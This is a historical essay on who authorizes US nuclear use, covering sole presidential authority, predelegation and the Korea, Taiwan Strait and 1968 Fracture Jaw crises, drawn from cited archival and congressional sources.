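# Who decides on nuclear use in a crisis: presidents, commanders and machines

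## How a nuclear launch is authorized and how authority can pass to the military

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state decides on nuclear use, orders it or prevents it. Nuclear-armed states reserve release authority, the power to order or permit the use of nuclear weapons, for their political leaders. A crisis pushes the decision toward military officers or automatic procedures, because missiles can arrive before leaders have had time to confer, an attack can cut a leader off from the forces, and a commander who is losing a battle has reason to ask for nuclear weapons.

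A nuclear weapon can be under human control without being under the elected leader's control. It is under human control if a person has to decide to fire it, but it is under the leader's control only if that person is the leader or is carrying out the leader's order. For example, if a submarine captain launched on his own judgment, a human would have controlled the weapon, but the president would have had no part in the decision.

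### Sole authority and the path of an order

In the United States the president alone can order nuclear use and needs no one's consent. This arrangement, known as sole authority, began as a restraint on the armed forces. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), a history and critique for the Federation of American Scientists, shows that President Truman had little to do with the order to bomb Hiroshima, which the secretary of war and the army chief of staff, George Marshall, approved. On August 10, 1945, the day after Nagasaki, Marshall wrote on a memo that the next bomb was not to be released over Japan without the president's express authority. In 1948 Truman told his defense secretary that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one, and that September the National Security Council made it formal policy that the president decides on nuclear use. The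 usual argument for sole authority today is that one person can decide quickly, before incoming missiles land.

The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes cases in which the military wakes up the president from cases in which the president wakes up the military. The procedure suits the first kind much better. Officers at the warning centers assess satellite and radar data and bring the president into an emergency conference, which would normally include the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's most senior officer) and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. The president might have less than ten minutes to decide. A military aide, always close by, carries a briefcase called the "football", which holds communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. The president can pick one of these options, ask Strategic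 Command for a new one if there is time, or wait.

To give the order, the president proves his identity with a code on a card nicknamed the "biscuit", which does not unlock the weapons. As Knight-Boyle describes the next steps, the Pentagon's command center converts the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, containing the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. Launch crews check the authentication codes against cards in their safes. A submarine launch reportedly takes four officers. On land, five crews of two officers each share a squadron of fifty missiles. Two crews turning their keys can launch the missiles even if the other six officers refuse, and nobody can recall them after launch.

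The secretary of defense and the generals can advise the president and question or object to a launch order, but they cannot veto it or order a launch themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service's current brief on launch authority, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the president's order.

The secretary of defense's role is not entirely clear. Brian McKeon, a former acting under secretary of defense, told senators in 2017 that the chain of command for long-range weapons runs from the president through the secretary to the head of Strategic Command. But the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes only a possible role for the secretary in confirming that the order came from the president, and adds that an officer in the command center could do this instead. So the secretary is formally in the chain of command, but the procedure can probably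 run without him. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs is not in the chain of command. General Mark Milley, then the chairman, told Congress in 2021 that he was part of a chain of communication but not of the chain of command.

### Always and never

Feaver described the basic design problem at the same 2017 hearing (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 2019). Deterrence requires that the weapons always work when the president orders their use, even after a devastating attack, while safety requires that nobody ever use one by accident or without a valid order. Measures that serve one aim tend to damage the other, a problem known as the always/never dilemma.

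A government that worries most about unauthorized use (the "never" concern) keeps both the authority and the codes at the top, but an enemy who kills the leader or cuts the communications may then paralyze the whole force. A government that worries most about being unable to launch when ordered (the "always" concern) gives commanders authority or codes in advance. An enemy then gains much less by striking the capital, but more people could start a nuclear war, including, as Feaver put it, "someone confused in the fog of battle."

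The best-known device on the "never" side is the permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed without the code. American bombs had no such locks in the 1940s, so whoever held one could detonate it. Members of Congress pressed for the locks, and the United States put them on weapons deployed close to potential battlefields, where theft or capture was a real worry. According to Knight-Boyle, submarine crews kept some technical ability to launch without contact with the national leadership until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting a coded control device to submarine missiles.

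A lock of this kind stops only people who lack the code, and the code works whether the order to use the weapon is wise or mad. The lock's value therefore depends on who keeps the codes and when they release them. Feaver considers the hardware less important than the rules for using it, and the rules less important than the people who apply them.

### Four routes to military control

Officers can gain a say over nuclear use by request, predelegation, devolution or physical possession of the weapons. Historical accounts often fail to distinguish these routes, although they leave the leader in very different positions.

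With a request, a commander asks for nuclear weapons and the president agrees. The president still decides, and does so with the actual situation in view, but the grant can leave a good deal open. Under NATO procedures as they stood in the early 1970s, the president would release a weapon to the alliance's supreme commander, who then kept discretion over whether to fire it. (The same officer also commanded American forces in Europe, and in that capacity the president could simply order him to.)

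Predelegation is permission given in advance for named commanders to use nuclear weapons if stated conditions arise. The president approves their use for a type of situation, perhaps years beforehand, and the commander later decides whether that situation has arrived, which may be the harder judgment. President Eisenhower gave such permission in the 1950s, to seven military officials according to the law article *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers*.

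Devolution passes release authority to a successor when the leader is dead or cannot be reached. The American line of succession consists of civilians, so in principle authority moves from one politician to another. In practice, officers would do much of the work of confirming that the president is dead or unreachable, finding the successor and connecting that person to the forces. If they cannot find a successor, the forces would have only the instructions written beforehand, if any, and relying on those would be predelegation.

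A crew in possession of a working weapon and everything needed to fire it can use it, whatever its orders are. This was one reason Truman refused in 1948 to move atomic bombs from civilian to military custody. Historians also need separate evidence of ability and permission, because an officer who could have fired a weapon may not have been allowed to, and one with written permission may not have had the codes.

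### What the law says about delegation

The fullest official answer in public on whether a president may lawfully delegate the power to order nuclear use to a general dates from 1975. That year, a House subcommittee chairman preparing hearings on the first use of nuclear weapons put the question to the Congressional Research Service. It replied in *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1975) that the president may delegate the power to subordinate officers "virtually without limitation."

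The Constitution makes the president commander in chief. Wartime presidents have routinely let officers choose tactics and weapons under that power, and the researchers could find no constitutional or statutory basis for treating nuclear weapons differently. They thought that neither of two relevant statutes prevented the president from delegating nuclear authority. The first lets him delegate functions to department heads and Senate-confirmed officials, but only if he does so in writing and publishes the delegation in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. The researchers thought this requirement could not bind a delegation of military command, because the commander-in-chief power is a separate source of authority. The second, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, lets the president direct the delivery of weapons to the military for such use "as he deems necessary", which they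 read as leaving him free to delegate.

But they thought a president probably could not transfer the responsibilities of commander in chief themselves, least of all to someone who answers partly to foreign governments, as NATO's supreme commander does. The argument about the breadth of presidential power also holds only "in the absence of a specific congressional restriction", so it does not settle what Congress could forbid. *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers* still treats that as a difficult question. It also points out that delegating to anyone below the secretary of defense moves control of war from civilians to soldiers, a drawback that the legal analysis can hide.

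The 1975 study also makes a practical case for delegating authority. The researchers wrote that a plan giving someone conditional authority would be a "logical and prudent precaution" in case a surprise attack disabled the president and his successor could not be reached. They had no access to classified documents and could not establish whether such a plan existed. The Pentagon told them that only the president could authorize use, but such official statements are weak evidence. In the 1964 election campaign, President Johnson said that no president could give up responsibility for the decision, even though secret instructions in force from 1957 to 1968 provided for a full nuclear response if the president died or disappeared during an attack.

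The current Congressional Research Service brief, which lists bills from 2025, also bases the president's sole authority on the role of commander in chief. It does not discuss delegation, so it does not repeat or withdraw the 1975 conclusion.

### The reckless president and the duty to refuse

Many Americans worry less about a commander who acts without the president than about a president who orders a strike that nobody else thinks justified. Rudesill (2021), in *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control*, distinguishes a rogue president, who orders an attack without justification, from a precipitous one, who orders it before anyone has properly examined the law, the consequences or the alternatives. He thinks the American system is built for a surprise attack and leaves both risks open. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that he was not very worried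 about a president who simply went crazy one day. He saw much less protection against a president who behaved erratically during a war, when an order would look less strange and a legal case for it would be easier to make.

American military law requires service members to obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones, and this duty is often cited as reassurance against an illegal nuclear strike. The law of armed conflict applies to nuclear weapons as it does to any others. A strike must be militarily necessary and must distinguish military targets from civilians, and the expected civilian harm must not be out of proportion to the military aim. General Robert Kehler, who led Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he would have refused an illegal nuclear order. If he had doubted an order's legality, he would have said that he had a question and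 was not ready to proceed. When Senator Ron Johnson asked what would happen then, Kehler said he did not know exactly.

McKeon guessed that if a commander refused a launch order, the president would tell the secretary of defense to order the commander to comply. If the commander still resisted, the president would need a new secretary or a new commander. McKeon called this a constitutional crisis, and it would be one, but the president could also get around the refusal this way.

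Very few people are in a position to refuse a launch order on legal grounds. Kehler recalled that as a young officer in a launch control center he had no way of knowing whether a target was lawful. Crews verify who sent an order, not whether it is legal, as the lawyer Ashley Nicolas noted at a 2019 event described by Miller in *NTI Seminar*. The duty to disobey covers "manifestly" unlawful orders, a hard standard to apply in a crisis, and no statute obliges the president to take legal advice first. Lawyers have also reviewed the prepared options in advance, so an order to carry one out looks lawful. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal, which also seems the realistic reading of Kehler's testimony.

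Senior officials have sometimes tried to add their own check on the president's authority. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Nixon's behavior, reportedly told military officials to come to him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on a nuclear order from the president. Knight-Boyle takes the story from a newspaper obituary published four decades later, so it is better evidence that Schlesinger was afraid than that his instruction would have worked. She doubts that subordinates would have had to obey him. If they had, humans would still have controlled the weapons, but two appointed officials would have held a veto over the elected president.

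Most proposed reforms involve the same trade-off. At the 2017 hearing, Senator Tom Udall asked whether a first strike should need a second signature, perhaps the vice president's. That would restrain a reckless president, but if the rule also covered retaliation, an attacker would have one more person to kill or cut off. The obvious remedy is to let commanders act when the signatories are out of reach, which is predelegation again. Locks and strict code rules restrain a reckless commander, but they also prevent a loyal crew from launching if the message it needs never arrives. Feaver also warned the senators of what he called the paradox of control, in which tighter restrictions give units with a job to do more reason to devise workarounds that their superiors may not know about.

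## Requests from commanders in Korea, the Taiwan Strait and Vietnam

Presidents can refuse a request for nuclear weapons, so requests seem to threaten presidential control less than predelegation does, but some of the officials who planned the Vietnam War doubted that refusing would be simple. In November 1964 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a White House meeting that he could not imagine the United States considering nuclear weapons in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, thought that in some circumstances there might be political and military pressure to do so. The meeting did not settle the point, according to Tannenwald's (2003) account in *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War*, a draft chapter of a history of the taboo on nuclear use.

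### Why a request would be hard to refuse

A president faces the most direct pressure to use nuclear weapons when troops he has already sent into danger need rescuing. If a garrison is about to fall and its commander says that nuclear weapons would save it, refusing may mean those soldiers die within days, while the harm from using the weapons is more spread out and harder to picture. American generals treated this as one of the best cases for nuclear use. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff from 1964, opposed nuclear strikes on supply lines in Vietnam, but according to Tannenwald he would have accepted them to save a force facing destruction. President Kennedy seems to have seen the danger early. He decided against intervening in Laos in 1961 once he realized that American troops would be outnumbered and that his military chiefs would count on nuclear weapons to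 compensate.

A president thousands of miles away also cannot judge for himself whether a position will hold. He relies on the commander making the request for information about the enemy's strength, the reserves and the weather. An adviser who objects has to argue that a general has misread his own battlefield. But the general knows no more than the president's diplomats about whether a nuclear strike would bring China or the Soviet Union into the war. In Vietnam, the Joint Chiefs consistently rated that risk lower than the civilians did.

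Detailed planning adds to the pressure. A finished plan already specifies targets, aircraft and explosive yields, so the president can approve or reject it but can hardly redesign it in the middle of a battle. Critics make a similar complaint about the procedures for answering a missile attack. Plans also shape what commanders expect. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific in the early 1960s, thought commanders in a major ground war needed the freedom to use battlefield nuclear weapons because the contingency plans assumed it. A president who refused would then be denying his commanders something they had counted on when they accepted the mission.

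A president who refuses a commander's request for nuclear weapons also risks being blamed for a defeat. If the battle is lost, his opponents can point to the weapon he withheld, whereas if he approves the request, he can claim to have followed military advice. In 1968 Representative Wayne Hays said it would be "completely stupid" to let the enemy annihilate a large American force without using nuclear weapons. However, a president could also be blamed for using them.

 

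A president who approved a commander's request to use nuclear weapons would be responsible for everything that followed, and most of the public did not want him to approve it. In Harris polls taken before and after the Tet offensive of early 1968, about 25 percent of Americans favored using atomic ground weapons in Vietnam and 55 percent opposed it.

Finally, officials may take the presence of nuclear weapons as permission to use them. Under Secretary of State George Ball warned in October 1964 that a war with China would bring "mounting pressure" for nuclear use. He wrote that officials could explain away the decision not to use nuclear weapons in the Korean War by saying that the United States had no battlefield nuclear weapons in 1950, "yet we do have them today." A working group of the Joint Chiefs wrote that possible use was "of course why we spend billions to have them." By mid-1967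 the United States kept about 3,200 nuclear weapons ashore in the Pacific, and more on aircraft carriers, but none in South Vietnam. The Marines who landed there in 1965 brought howitzers that could fire nuclear shells but left the nuclear shells behind. A president therefore had to approve moving the weapons before anyone could ask to fire them, which gave him an extra chance to refuse. NATO commanders had a formal procedure for requesting release, and their weapons were much closer to the front.

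### Truman and MacArthur in Korea

In late November 1950 Chinese armies were driving General Douglas MacArthur's United Nations forces south through Korea. On November 30 President Truman told reporters that there had always been "active consideration" of using the atomic bomb, and that the commander in the field would be in charge of the weapons. The White House corrected him the same day, saying that only the president could authorize the bomb's use and that he had not done so. If he did, the field commander would be in charge of delivering it.

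By the usual account, MacArthur asked on December 9 for discretion as field commander to use atomic weapons, and on December 24 he sent Washington a list of targets that would have required more than two dozen bombs. The first message mattered more for release authority because it was in substance a request for predelegation, which would have let MacArthur decide when to use the weapons. The target list is weaker evidence of what he wanted, because listing targets is not the same as asking to bomb them, and because MacArthur said in 1960 that his headquarters had never discussed atomic bombing with Washington. Neither message got him any authority to use the bomb.

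Truman sent nuclear weapon components to the Pacific island of Guam as a signal to China and the Soviet Union, although Burr and Kimball (2022), in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, conclude that he otherwise saw military use of the bomb as virtually "taboo." In April 1951 he went further and transferred nine atomic bombs from civilian to military custody, which he had refused to do in 1948. The Joint Chiefs kept them under Strategic Air Command, partly because they feared that MacArthur might act too soon. Five days after approving the transfer, Truman dismissed MacArthur, who had publicly opposed his policy of limiting the war.

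So the weapons moved closer to the war, but the general who wanted them did not control them. A president can deploy weapons without letting the local commander use them if a different officer holds them and takes orders from Washington. Korea is a weaker test of whether a president can refuse to use atomic bombs to save an army, because the front stabilized early in 1951 without them and the military case for using them became much less urgent.

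### Eisenhower and the Taiwan Strait

President Eisenhower at first talked about nuclear weapons much more casually than Truman had. In the crisis of 1954–55, China bombarded islands just off its coast that were held by the rival Chinese government on Taiwan. Eisenhower said publicly during the crisis that in a war with China nuclear weapons could be used "as a bullet or anything else." When China began shelling the islands again in August 1958, the United States sent nuclear-armed aircraft carriers.

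Morton Halperin's 1966 study of the crisis for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Pentagon, describes what the commanders wanted. General Laurence Kuter, who led the Air Force in the Pacific, sought authority to use nuclear weapons from the start of any fighting. He saw merit in a plan that limited the first strikes to Chinese airfields, because it would make it harder for skeptics in Washington to insist on conventional bombs. General Nathan Twining, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that if strikes on the airfields did not stop China, the United States would have to attack targets as far north as Shanghai. He expected nuclear retaliation against Taiwan and thought the United States would have to accept this if its policy was to defend the islands.

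Kuter's argument is good evidence that military planning can pressure a president, because he favored a plan partly for its effect on the people who had to approve it. The first step put to them would have been small, but the chairman already expected that a much larger one might follow.

Eisenhower did not give the commanders what Kuter wanted, and instructed them to use only conventional weapons at first if fighting broke out. He told the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, that nuclear weapons were for the "big thing", meaning general war, and that using them would cross "a completely different line." Burr and Kimball take this as a sign that he too had come to see nuclear use as virtually taboo.

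In February 1965, the retired Eisenhower advised President Johnson that if China entered the Vietnam War, the United States should use nuclear weapons if necessary. He also said that the country should not feel bound by the "gentleman's agreement" against using them in Korea. Tannenwald considers this advice consistent with what he had said as president. His restraint in the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis may therefore have owed as much to the islands' small value as to any settled objection to using nuclear weapons.

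Eisenhower's instruction kept commanders from using nuclear weapons at the outset, but they could still have asked for them if a conventional battle went badly, when refusing would have been hardest. China never tried to invade the islands, so he never had to make that decision.

### Fracture Jaw, Vietnam, 1968

In January 1968, between 15,000 and 20,000 North Vietnamese troops surrounded about 6,000 Marines at Khe Sanh, a base near the demilitarized zone between North and South Vietnam. Johnson feared another Dien Bien Phu, the siege that led to France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954. On January 29, North Vietnam and its southern allies launched the Tet offensive, a series of surprise attacks on more than 100 cities and towns. Milonopoulos (2018), in *How Close Did the United States Actually Get to Using Nuclear Weapons*, used papers from Johnson's presidential library to reconstruct what followed.

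On January 31, Robert Ginsburgh, a White House aide to National Security Adviser Walt Rostow, wrote to Wheeler that if the situation at Khe Sanh became desperate, "the issue of using TAC NUCS [tactical nuclear weapons] will be raised." He suggested a private channel to General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, and wanted any plans "very very very closely held."

Wheeler cabled Westmoreland and Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the head of Pacific Command, on February 1. He thought nuclear use unlikely, but he asked whether the area had suitable targets, whether they should do some planning, and what main arguments they saw for and against nuclear use. Sharp replied that planning was already "well underway." A special group on Okinawa was working in strict secrecy under the code name Fracture Jaw. Sharp also considered nuclear use a "very remote" possibility, but said that "military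 prudence alone" required detailed work on the warheads and how to deliver them.

Wheeler also testified to a closed Senate committee that day. According to leaks reported in Time's *The Nuclear Rumble*, he said in answer to a senator's hypothetical question that the Pentagon would recommend using nuclear weapons if the outcome at Khe Sanh depended on them. He had already told the senators that he believed the base could hold without them.

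On February 2 Rostow sent Johnson a memo on how to prevent a battlefield crisis in which Westmoreland and the Joint Chiefs "would ask you to release tactical nuclear weapons." He proposed offering Westmoreland an extra reserve division and advised Johnson to tell Wheeler privately that it was his duty to make such a request less likely. The memo did not mention the planning on Okinawa. Milonopoulos leaves open whether Rostow was unaware of it or was afraid to tell the president.

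Johnson spoke to Wheeler that evening. Wheeler then passed on Westmoreland's view that nuclear weapons "should not be required in the present situation," but that nuclear weapons or chemical agents would be "active candidates for employment" against massed troops if conditions near the demilitarized zone changed dramatically. On February 3 Rostow apologized to Johnson and took the blame, writing that he had let Ginsburgh raise the matter informally and had not expected it to lead to any formal staff work.

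The planning continued anyway. On February 7 Sharp judged the Okinawa group's plan "conceptually sound" and detailed enough to carry out, and asked Westmoreland to send his own supporting plan quickly. Westmoreland approved that plan on February 10.

By then the story was leaking. On February 9 Senator Eugene McCarthy, who was challenging Johnson for the Democratic nomination, said he knew of demands for nuclear weapons in Vietnam. Senator William Fulbright asked the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, about reports that nuclear specialists had visited South Vietnam. The specialists had gone to inspect an electronic barrier against infiltration. On the morning of February 10 Johnson questioned Rostow, who assured him that there were no nuclear weapons in South Vietnam and that only the president could authorize putting them there. That afternoon Johnson asked McNamara the same thing.

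Within hours of Westmoreland's approval, Wheeler told Sharp not to forward any Fracture Jaw plans until the Joint Chiefs asked for them, or until a critical situation arose that "in your judgment" required the chiefs to consider them. Sharp could therefore make Washington consider nuclear use, though he had no power to use a nuclear weapon himself. On February 12 he ordered Westmoreland to "discontinue all planning for Fracture Jaw" and to make sure that nobody revealed the plan or its existence.

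The evidence that President Johnson personally gave the order to stop comes mainly from his aide Tom Johnson, who recalled that the president was "extraordinarily upset" and "forcefully sent word through Rostow". The cables fit that account. The timing suggests that the publicity also mattered, since the planning continued for more than a week after the president first talked with Wheeler and ended three days after McCarthy spoke. In *There's More to the Story of LBJ's Contemplation of Nuking Vietnam*, the journalist Bowden (2018) thinks that the horrified public reaction almost certainly helped to end the plan.

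### How Washington shaped the requests

During the same days, Wheeler was urging Westmoreland to ask for more troops. Their cables are published in the State Department Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1964-1968, Volume VI, Vietnam, January-August 1968*. "In summary, if you need more troops, ask for them," Wheeler wrote on February 7. Westmoreland did so the next day and mentioned that Khe Sanh could be lost. On February 9, Wheeler suggested a more urgent request and told Westmoreland to hold back a separate, longer-term one until March so that it would not endanger the first.

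Wheeler met Johnson the same day and told him that Westmoreland needed 15 more battalions and was probably dictating the message at that moment. Rostow gave Johnson a message from Westmoreland on February 12, the day Sharp shut down Fracture Jaw. Rostow's covering note, which the Office of the Historian also reproduces, called the message "loud and clear and, in my judgment, correct."

These troop cables show that a commander's request may be partly the work of his superiors, who can invite, time or discourage it. They do not show that Wheeler wanted reinforcements in order to avoid a nuclear request, although Rostow clearly saw an extra division that way. The superiors' influence helped Johnson in February 1968. But a chairman who favored nuclear use could have coaxed a nuclear request out of Westmoreland, as Wheeler did with the request for troops, and the president might have taken it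 for Westmoreland's independent judgment.

Some accounts of Fracture Jaw have overstated how far Westmoreland went, and others have understated it. In October 2018 the *New York Times* reported in a headline that he had "moved to place nuclear arms in South Vietnam", and Gregg Jones attacked the story in *That sensational New York Times story about LBJ saving America*. The cables that Milonopoulos quotes show that Westmoreland approved a plan, but they do not include a request to Johnson to release nuclear weapons or an order to ship them.

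On February 16 Johnson told reporters that, as far as he was aware, the Joint Chiefs had never "considered or made a recommendation" about using nuclear weapons. Three days later he told Eisenhower by telephone that the chiefs "have never made a study", according to the Presidential Recordings Program's transcript, *Lyndon B. Johnson and Dwight D. Eisenhower on 19 February 1968*. The planners on Okinawa worked for Pacific Command, so the statement may have been narrowly defensible, but it hid the fact that the chairman had asked for the commanders' views and that they had produced a plan.

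### What the refusals show about a faster crisis

Truman, Eisenhower and Johnson gave their commanders no new authority to use nuclear weapons in these crises, and none of the three presidents ordered a nuclear strike. This is evidence that a president can resist his generals. But none of the three is known to have faced the hardest request, from a commander who says his force will be destroyed within hours unless he can use nuclear weapons at once. MacArthur and Kuter wanted authority in advance, and Westmoreland had a plan for a situation that never arose.

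Johnson came closest to authorizing nuclear use. The Joint Chiefs could not promise him that Khe Sanh would hold without nuclear weapons if bad weather kept conventional aircraft away. The base held. B-52 bombers dropped more than 100,000 tons of explosives around it, and Johnson let Westmoreland use a secret type of fragmentation shell and grenade. Westmoreland still wrote in his memoirs that failing to consider the nuclear alternative had been a mistake, and he would surely have objected more strongly if the Marines had been overrun.

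Johnson also had advisers ready to oppose the military. Bundy believed McNamara and Rusk would have resigned if the president had asked for a decision to use the bomb in Vietnam. The military case was also open to dispute. In 1966 four scientists from the JASON group, which advised the Pentagon, studied battlefield nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia and found no decisive advantage in using them. They estimated that cutting supply routes such as the Ho Chi Minh Trail would take 3,000 weapons a year, and warned that American bases would be more vulnerable to nuclear attack than guerrillas would. But they conceded that the weapons could work against large, concentrated bodies of troops, which were the target Westmoreland had in mind. At Khe Sanh, the terrain may have been a better objection. A senior officer in the field told Time that it was "not nuke country", because the hills would limit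 the blast and the Marines were too close to the enemy.

Twelve days passed between Ginsburgh's memo and Sharp's order to stop, long enough for Johnson to learn from a leak how far the planning had gone, for senators to ask questions, and for White House staff to look for conventional alternatives. On February 9 Wheeler told Johnson that the fastest options would get five Marine battalions to Vietnam in three days and an airborne division in five, plus two days to alert the troops and assemble the aircraft. If Khe Sanh had been collapsing that afternoon, Rostow's extra division would have arrived too late to prevent a request to the president for nuclear weapons.

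The three presidents could also accept losing the battle. A defeat in Korea, on the offshore islands or at Khe Sanh would have been serious, but it would not have destroyed the United States or its nuclear forces. Bundy recalled that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply played very little part in the decision not to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam. The secret emergency instructions to commanders, which the National Security Archive describes, did not apply to Khe Sanh because Johnson was alive and could be reached. A president who believed that missiles were on their way would have far less time to question his commanders, and he would have to consider that he might lose the weapons, the capital and his own life if he waited.

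## Eisenhower's advance authorization to commanders and its later history

Between 1956 and 1960, Eisenhower gave several senior commanders written permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack came and they could not get a decision from him in time. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept the arrangement, which was code-named Furtherance by 1964. It stayed secret until the early 1980s. An analyst at the National Security Archive, a private research institute in Washington, published the main text after an eight-year effort to obtain it (Burr 2001). Parts are still classified.

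### Why Eisenhower gave authority in advance

In the mid-1950s the United States had almost no early warning of an attack and no quick, reliable way to send an order from the president to the forces. Knight-Boyle traces advance authorization, or predelegation, to these weaknesses. At a National Security Council meeting in February 1956, Eisenhower asked the members to imagine a field commander whose radar showed "a flock of enemy bombers" about to attack him. He suggested that the commander would surely use every weapon he had. In March he approved a policy statement with a new sentence under which the president would decide what authorization to give in advance.

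Eisenhower imagined a commander who could perhaps have reached Washington but had no time to wait for an answer. After a surprise attack on the capital, a commander might have time but nobody to call. Predelegation came to cover both situations. In the first, it takes the decision away from a living president, but in the second it does so only if a successor has survived.

The military had been asking for such authority for years. General Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers, argued in 1950 that senior officers must be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, write that LeMay later believed he had this authority in practice. In 1957 he told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviets massing their planes for an attack, he would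 destroy them before they took off. That would have been a first strike on a general's own judgment, so Eisenhower had reason to want written rules even if he trusted his commanders.

### From air defense to retaliation

Eisenhower's first advance authorization, in April 1956, covered the least dangerous case, air defense. It allowed nuclear weapons to be fired at attacking aircraft over the United States, its territories and its coastal approaches. According to the National Security Archive, he thought that using them against military targets some distance from civilians was "a very much less serious matter" than other nuclear use. Feaver and Geers also find the case for predelegation much stronger for air-defense weapons, because they are useful only for a very short time and would explode mostly in American and Canadian airspace. A mistaken shot would be terrible, but it would put less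 pressure on the Soviet Union to retaliate than an explosion on Soviet soil.

On May 22, 1957, Eisenhower signed a much broader authorization. It also covered defense against attack from the sea, defense of American forces abroad and in international waters, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. A week earlier, State Department officials Smith and Bowie had advised Secretary of State John Foster Dulles in *Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1957) to accept delegation to the head of Strategic Air Command if a nuclear attack cut communications with the president.

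Eisenhower gave the new authorization in 1957, but it could not take effect until the Pentagon had drafted detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and Eisenhower had approved them. That took until 1959. Like many accounts, *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) dates the wider delegation from 1957, when commanders did not yet have instructions under it.

Concerns about allies caused much of the delay. Dulles warned at a meeting on June 27, 1958, that the instructions were bound to leak, and that allied governments might then try to restrict American nuclear weapons or even expel American forces. The State Department had also argued that the president gained politically from keeping control of nuclear use, but Dulles did not press the point. Eisenhower agreed that commanders defending their forces on foreign soil must not violate agreements with the host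 country. He also had the State Department review those agreements and seek changes to any that made it harder for American forces to defend themselves.

The August 1958 draft left some alarming problems unresolved. Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, reviewed it for the White House in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*. The draft defined an attack as a major assault that posed "an immediate and vital military threat", yet one of its examples was a single submarine trying to enter a major American port underwater. It also let commanders assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft engaged in an attack was Soviet or Chinese, but Lay asked whether it might belong to a Middle Eastern country. He also noted that, because the draft allowed strikes on attacking forces inside Soviet-bloc territory, defense with long-range weapons could amount to retaliation.

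Eisenhower approved general instructions early in 1959, subject to revision, and versions for individual commanders late that year. The surviving text carries revision dates from January 28, 1959, to May 12, 1960. In Burr's summary of that text, the submarine in the example is launching missiles at the United States, which is a far better sign of an attack.

### What the instructions allowed

The commanders with this authority included the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command. The secretary of defense could also order retaliation if he could not reach the president or a successor, according to the National Security Archive (2001). The 1957 authorization had allowed delegation down to the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces. By December 1958 Eisenhower was insisting that any delegation to an officer at that level, such as the commander of the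 Seventh Army in Europe, have his specific approval.

Commanders could use nuclear weapons when "the urgency of time and circumstances" clearly left no chance of a specific decision by the president. Whether they first had to try to consult him depended on the attack. McGeorge Bundy summarized the rules for Johnson in September 1964, when they were still essentially Eisenhower's. Senior commanders could use nuclear weapons against bombers approaching the United States, or submarines about to fire missiles at it, without consulting the president. If the Soviet Union attacked the continental United States or American forces abroad, a commander first had to "make every effort" to consult the president or his successor, so far as this was "consistent with the preservation of his command." Under that last condition, a general who believed his headquarters had only minutes left could reasonably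 decide that he had tried hard enough.

If the United States had suffered a nuclear attack and the president could not be reached, the head of Strategic Air Command could order an attack on Soviet territory. Commanders abroad could not use nuclear weapons in response to "minor" incidents. They could use them only against forces that were attacking major American forces with the evident aim of making them militarily ineffective. They could not automatically strike the Soviet Union itself unless the United States was also under attack. Eisenhower hoped these limits would keep a battle over Berlin, for example, from becoming a general nuclear war. The Soviet government might not have observed similar limits, and American war planners were themselves preparing a massive opening strike.

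The authorization also covered non-nuclear attacks on forces abroad. If the Soviet Union and its allies had suddenly overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war. Burr explains that Eisenhower had reservations about this but found it consistent with his idea of deterrence. NATO already planned to use nuclear weapons early in any major war in central Europe. Eisenhower could accept the risk because he did not believe that Soviet leaders would choose their own destruction, and so thought the situation would probably never arise.

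All of this authority was temporary. The instructions to Strategic Air Command, published by the Office of the Historian as *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, describe it as effective only until the commander could communicate with the president or someone empowered to act for him. Bomber crews on a retaliatory mission were to know that they might be recalled before reaching their targets.

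Eisenhower wanted it to be "very clear" that a commander far from Washington knew "in fact" that an attack had happened. But the instructions to the Atlantic commander, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, contain a weaker test. He had to try every available means of communication, and once he had established that communications were impossible, he could assume that the United States had been attacked. The surviving passage allowed him to treat silence from Washington as evidence of an attack, although a severe enough communications failure would have produced the same silence. Censors have removed the surrounding text, which may have contained other safeguards.

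### Eisenhower's doubts

Eisenhower never seems to have been comfortable with predelegation. At the June 1958 meeting he said that giving authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out," although he admitted that the need for a rapid response might require "greater delegation." He kept tightening the wording, and the final instructions required each commander to make sure nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation" and limited nuclear use to "circumstances of grave necessity."

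In November 1959 Eisenhower wrote to Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, that he did not want the language of the instructions to look like "giving license" to use nuclear weapons. He told Gates to brief the commanders in person so that all would be "of one mind" about the letter and spirit of the instructions. He also wanted only six or seven top commanders to read them, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

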